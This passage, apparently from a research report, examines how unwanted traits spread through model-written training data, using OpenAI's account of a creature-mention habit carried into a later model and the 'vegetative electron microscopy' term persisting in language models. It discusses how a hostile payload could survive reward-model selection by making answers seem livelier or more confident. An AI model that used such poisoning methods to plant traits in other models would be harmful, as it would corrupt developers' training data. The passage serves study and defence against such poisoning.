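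This resembles the first two steps of an infection, in which a model writes an unwanted pattern in unrelated answers and the developer trains on them. It does not prove that the synthetic data caused the rise in GPT-5.5. OpenAI had begun to train that model before it found the cause, so the faulty score may have affected it directly. Distinguishing the two possible causes would require training a copy of GPT-5.5 with the same scores but without the model-written examples, and OpenAI reports no such test.

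When developers use a reward model to select synthetic data, it would remove some infected answers if it scored clean ones higher. In this case, the answers with the habit scored higher. An attacker could not rely on that with a hostile remark, but a payload that makes answers seem livelier or more confident might also score higher, and selection would then make it more common.

OpenAI's account shows that a leading developer reuses its models' output for fine-tuning, but it lacks the details needed to compare this practice with the experiments. It omits the share of the data that its models wrote and, apart from a later filter for creature words, how staff chose which answers to reuse. The share matters because, by the earlier calculation, the hostile opinion could persist if an infected model wrote about 3% of the next dataset. In the VIA experiments over several generations, each model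 apparently learned only from its predecessor's answers. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning would complicate the comparison further, since Liang and colleagues did not include it.

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025 and retired the Nerdy personality the following March. By then, the next model was already in training, and the company had to add an instruction to its coding assistant to suppress mentions of the creatures. The habit was conspicuous and harmless, staff and users were reporting it, and OpenAI had full access to its own data. A developer who had bought or collected answers from someone else's model could not have inspected how that model was trained.

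### A nonsense term in papers and models

"Vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing. Snoswell and colleagues trace it to two errors. Software that digitised two papers from the 1950s joined "vegetative" in one column to words in the next. Two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 also used the term in English, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025 it appeared in 22 papers. Retraction Watch (2025), which reports on misconduct and errors in science, found that one publisher had retracted a paper containing the term and another had defended the wording.

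Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the term by giving them passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently supplied the nonsense term, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in the later models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The term's entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, is worded more cautiously, stating that such models "may reproduce" it.

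The accident shows that a rare string from the web can persist in models from more than one company across several releases, but it does not show that one model passed it to another. Snoswell and colleagues compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 could both have learned the term from it without training on GPT-3's answers.

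Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates fraudulent papers, suggested to Retraction Watch that an AI model had picked up the term from a badly scanned article and that fraudulent authors had then copied the model's text. Later models could learn the error from those papers on the web. But this is conjecture, and the term could have entered the literature without a language model, since the 2017 and 2019 papers predate GPT-3.

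The accident also provides little evidence of how often a model would write the term unprompted. Snoswell and colleagues prompted models with passages that led up to the term, much as a tester would use a trigger, and did not count how often it appeared in answers to ordinary questions. Unlike a VIA payload, a term for a laboratory technique probably appears almost only when its subject comes up. To measure how readily the term spreads from model to model, a researcher could give one of these models several thousand prompts from a general instruction dataset, search the answers for the term, and use those answers to train a model known not to have learned it.
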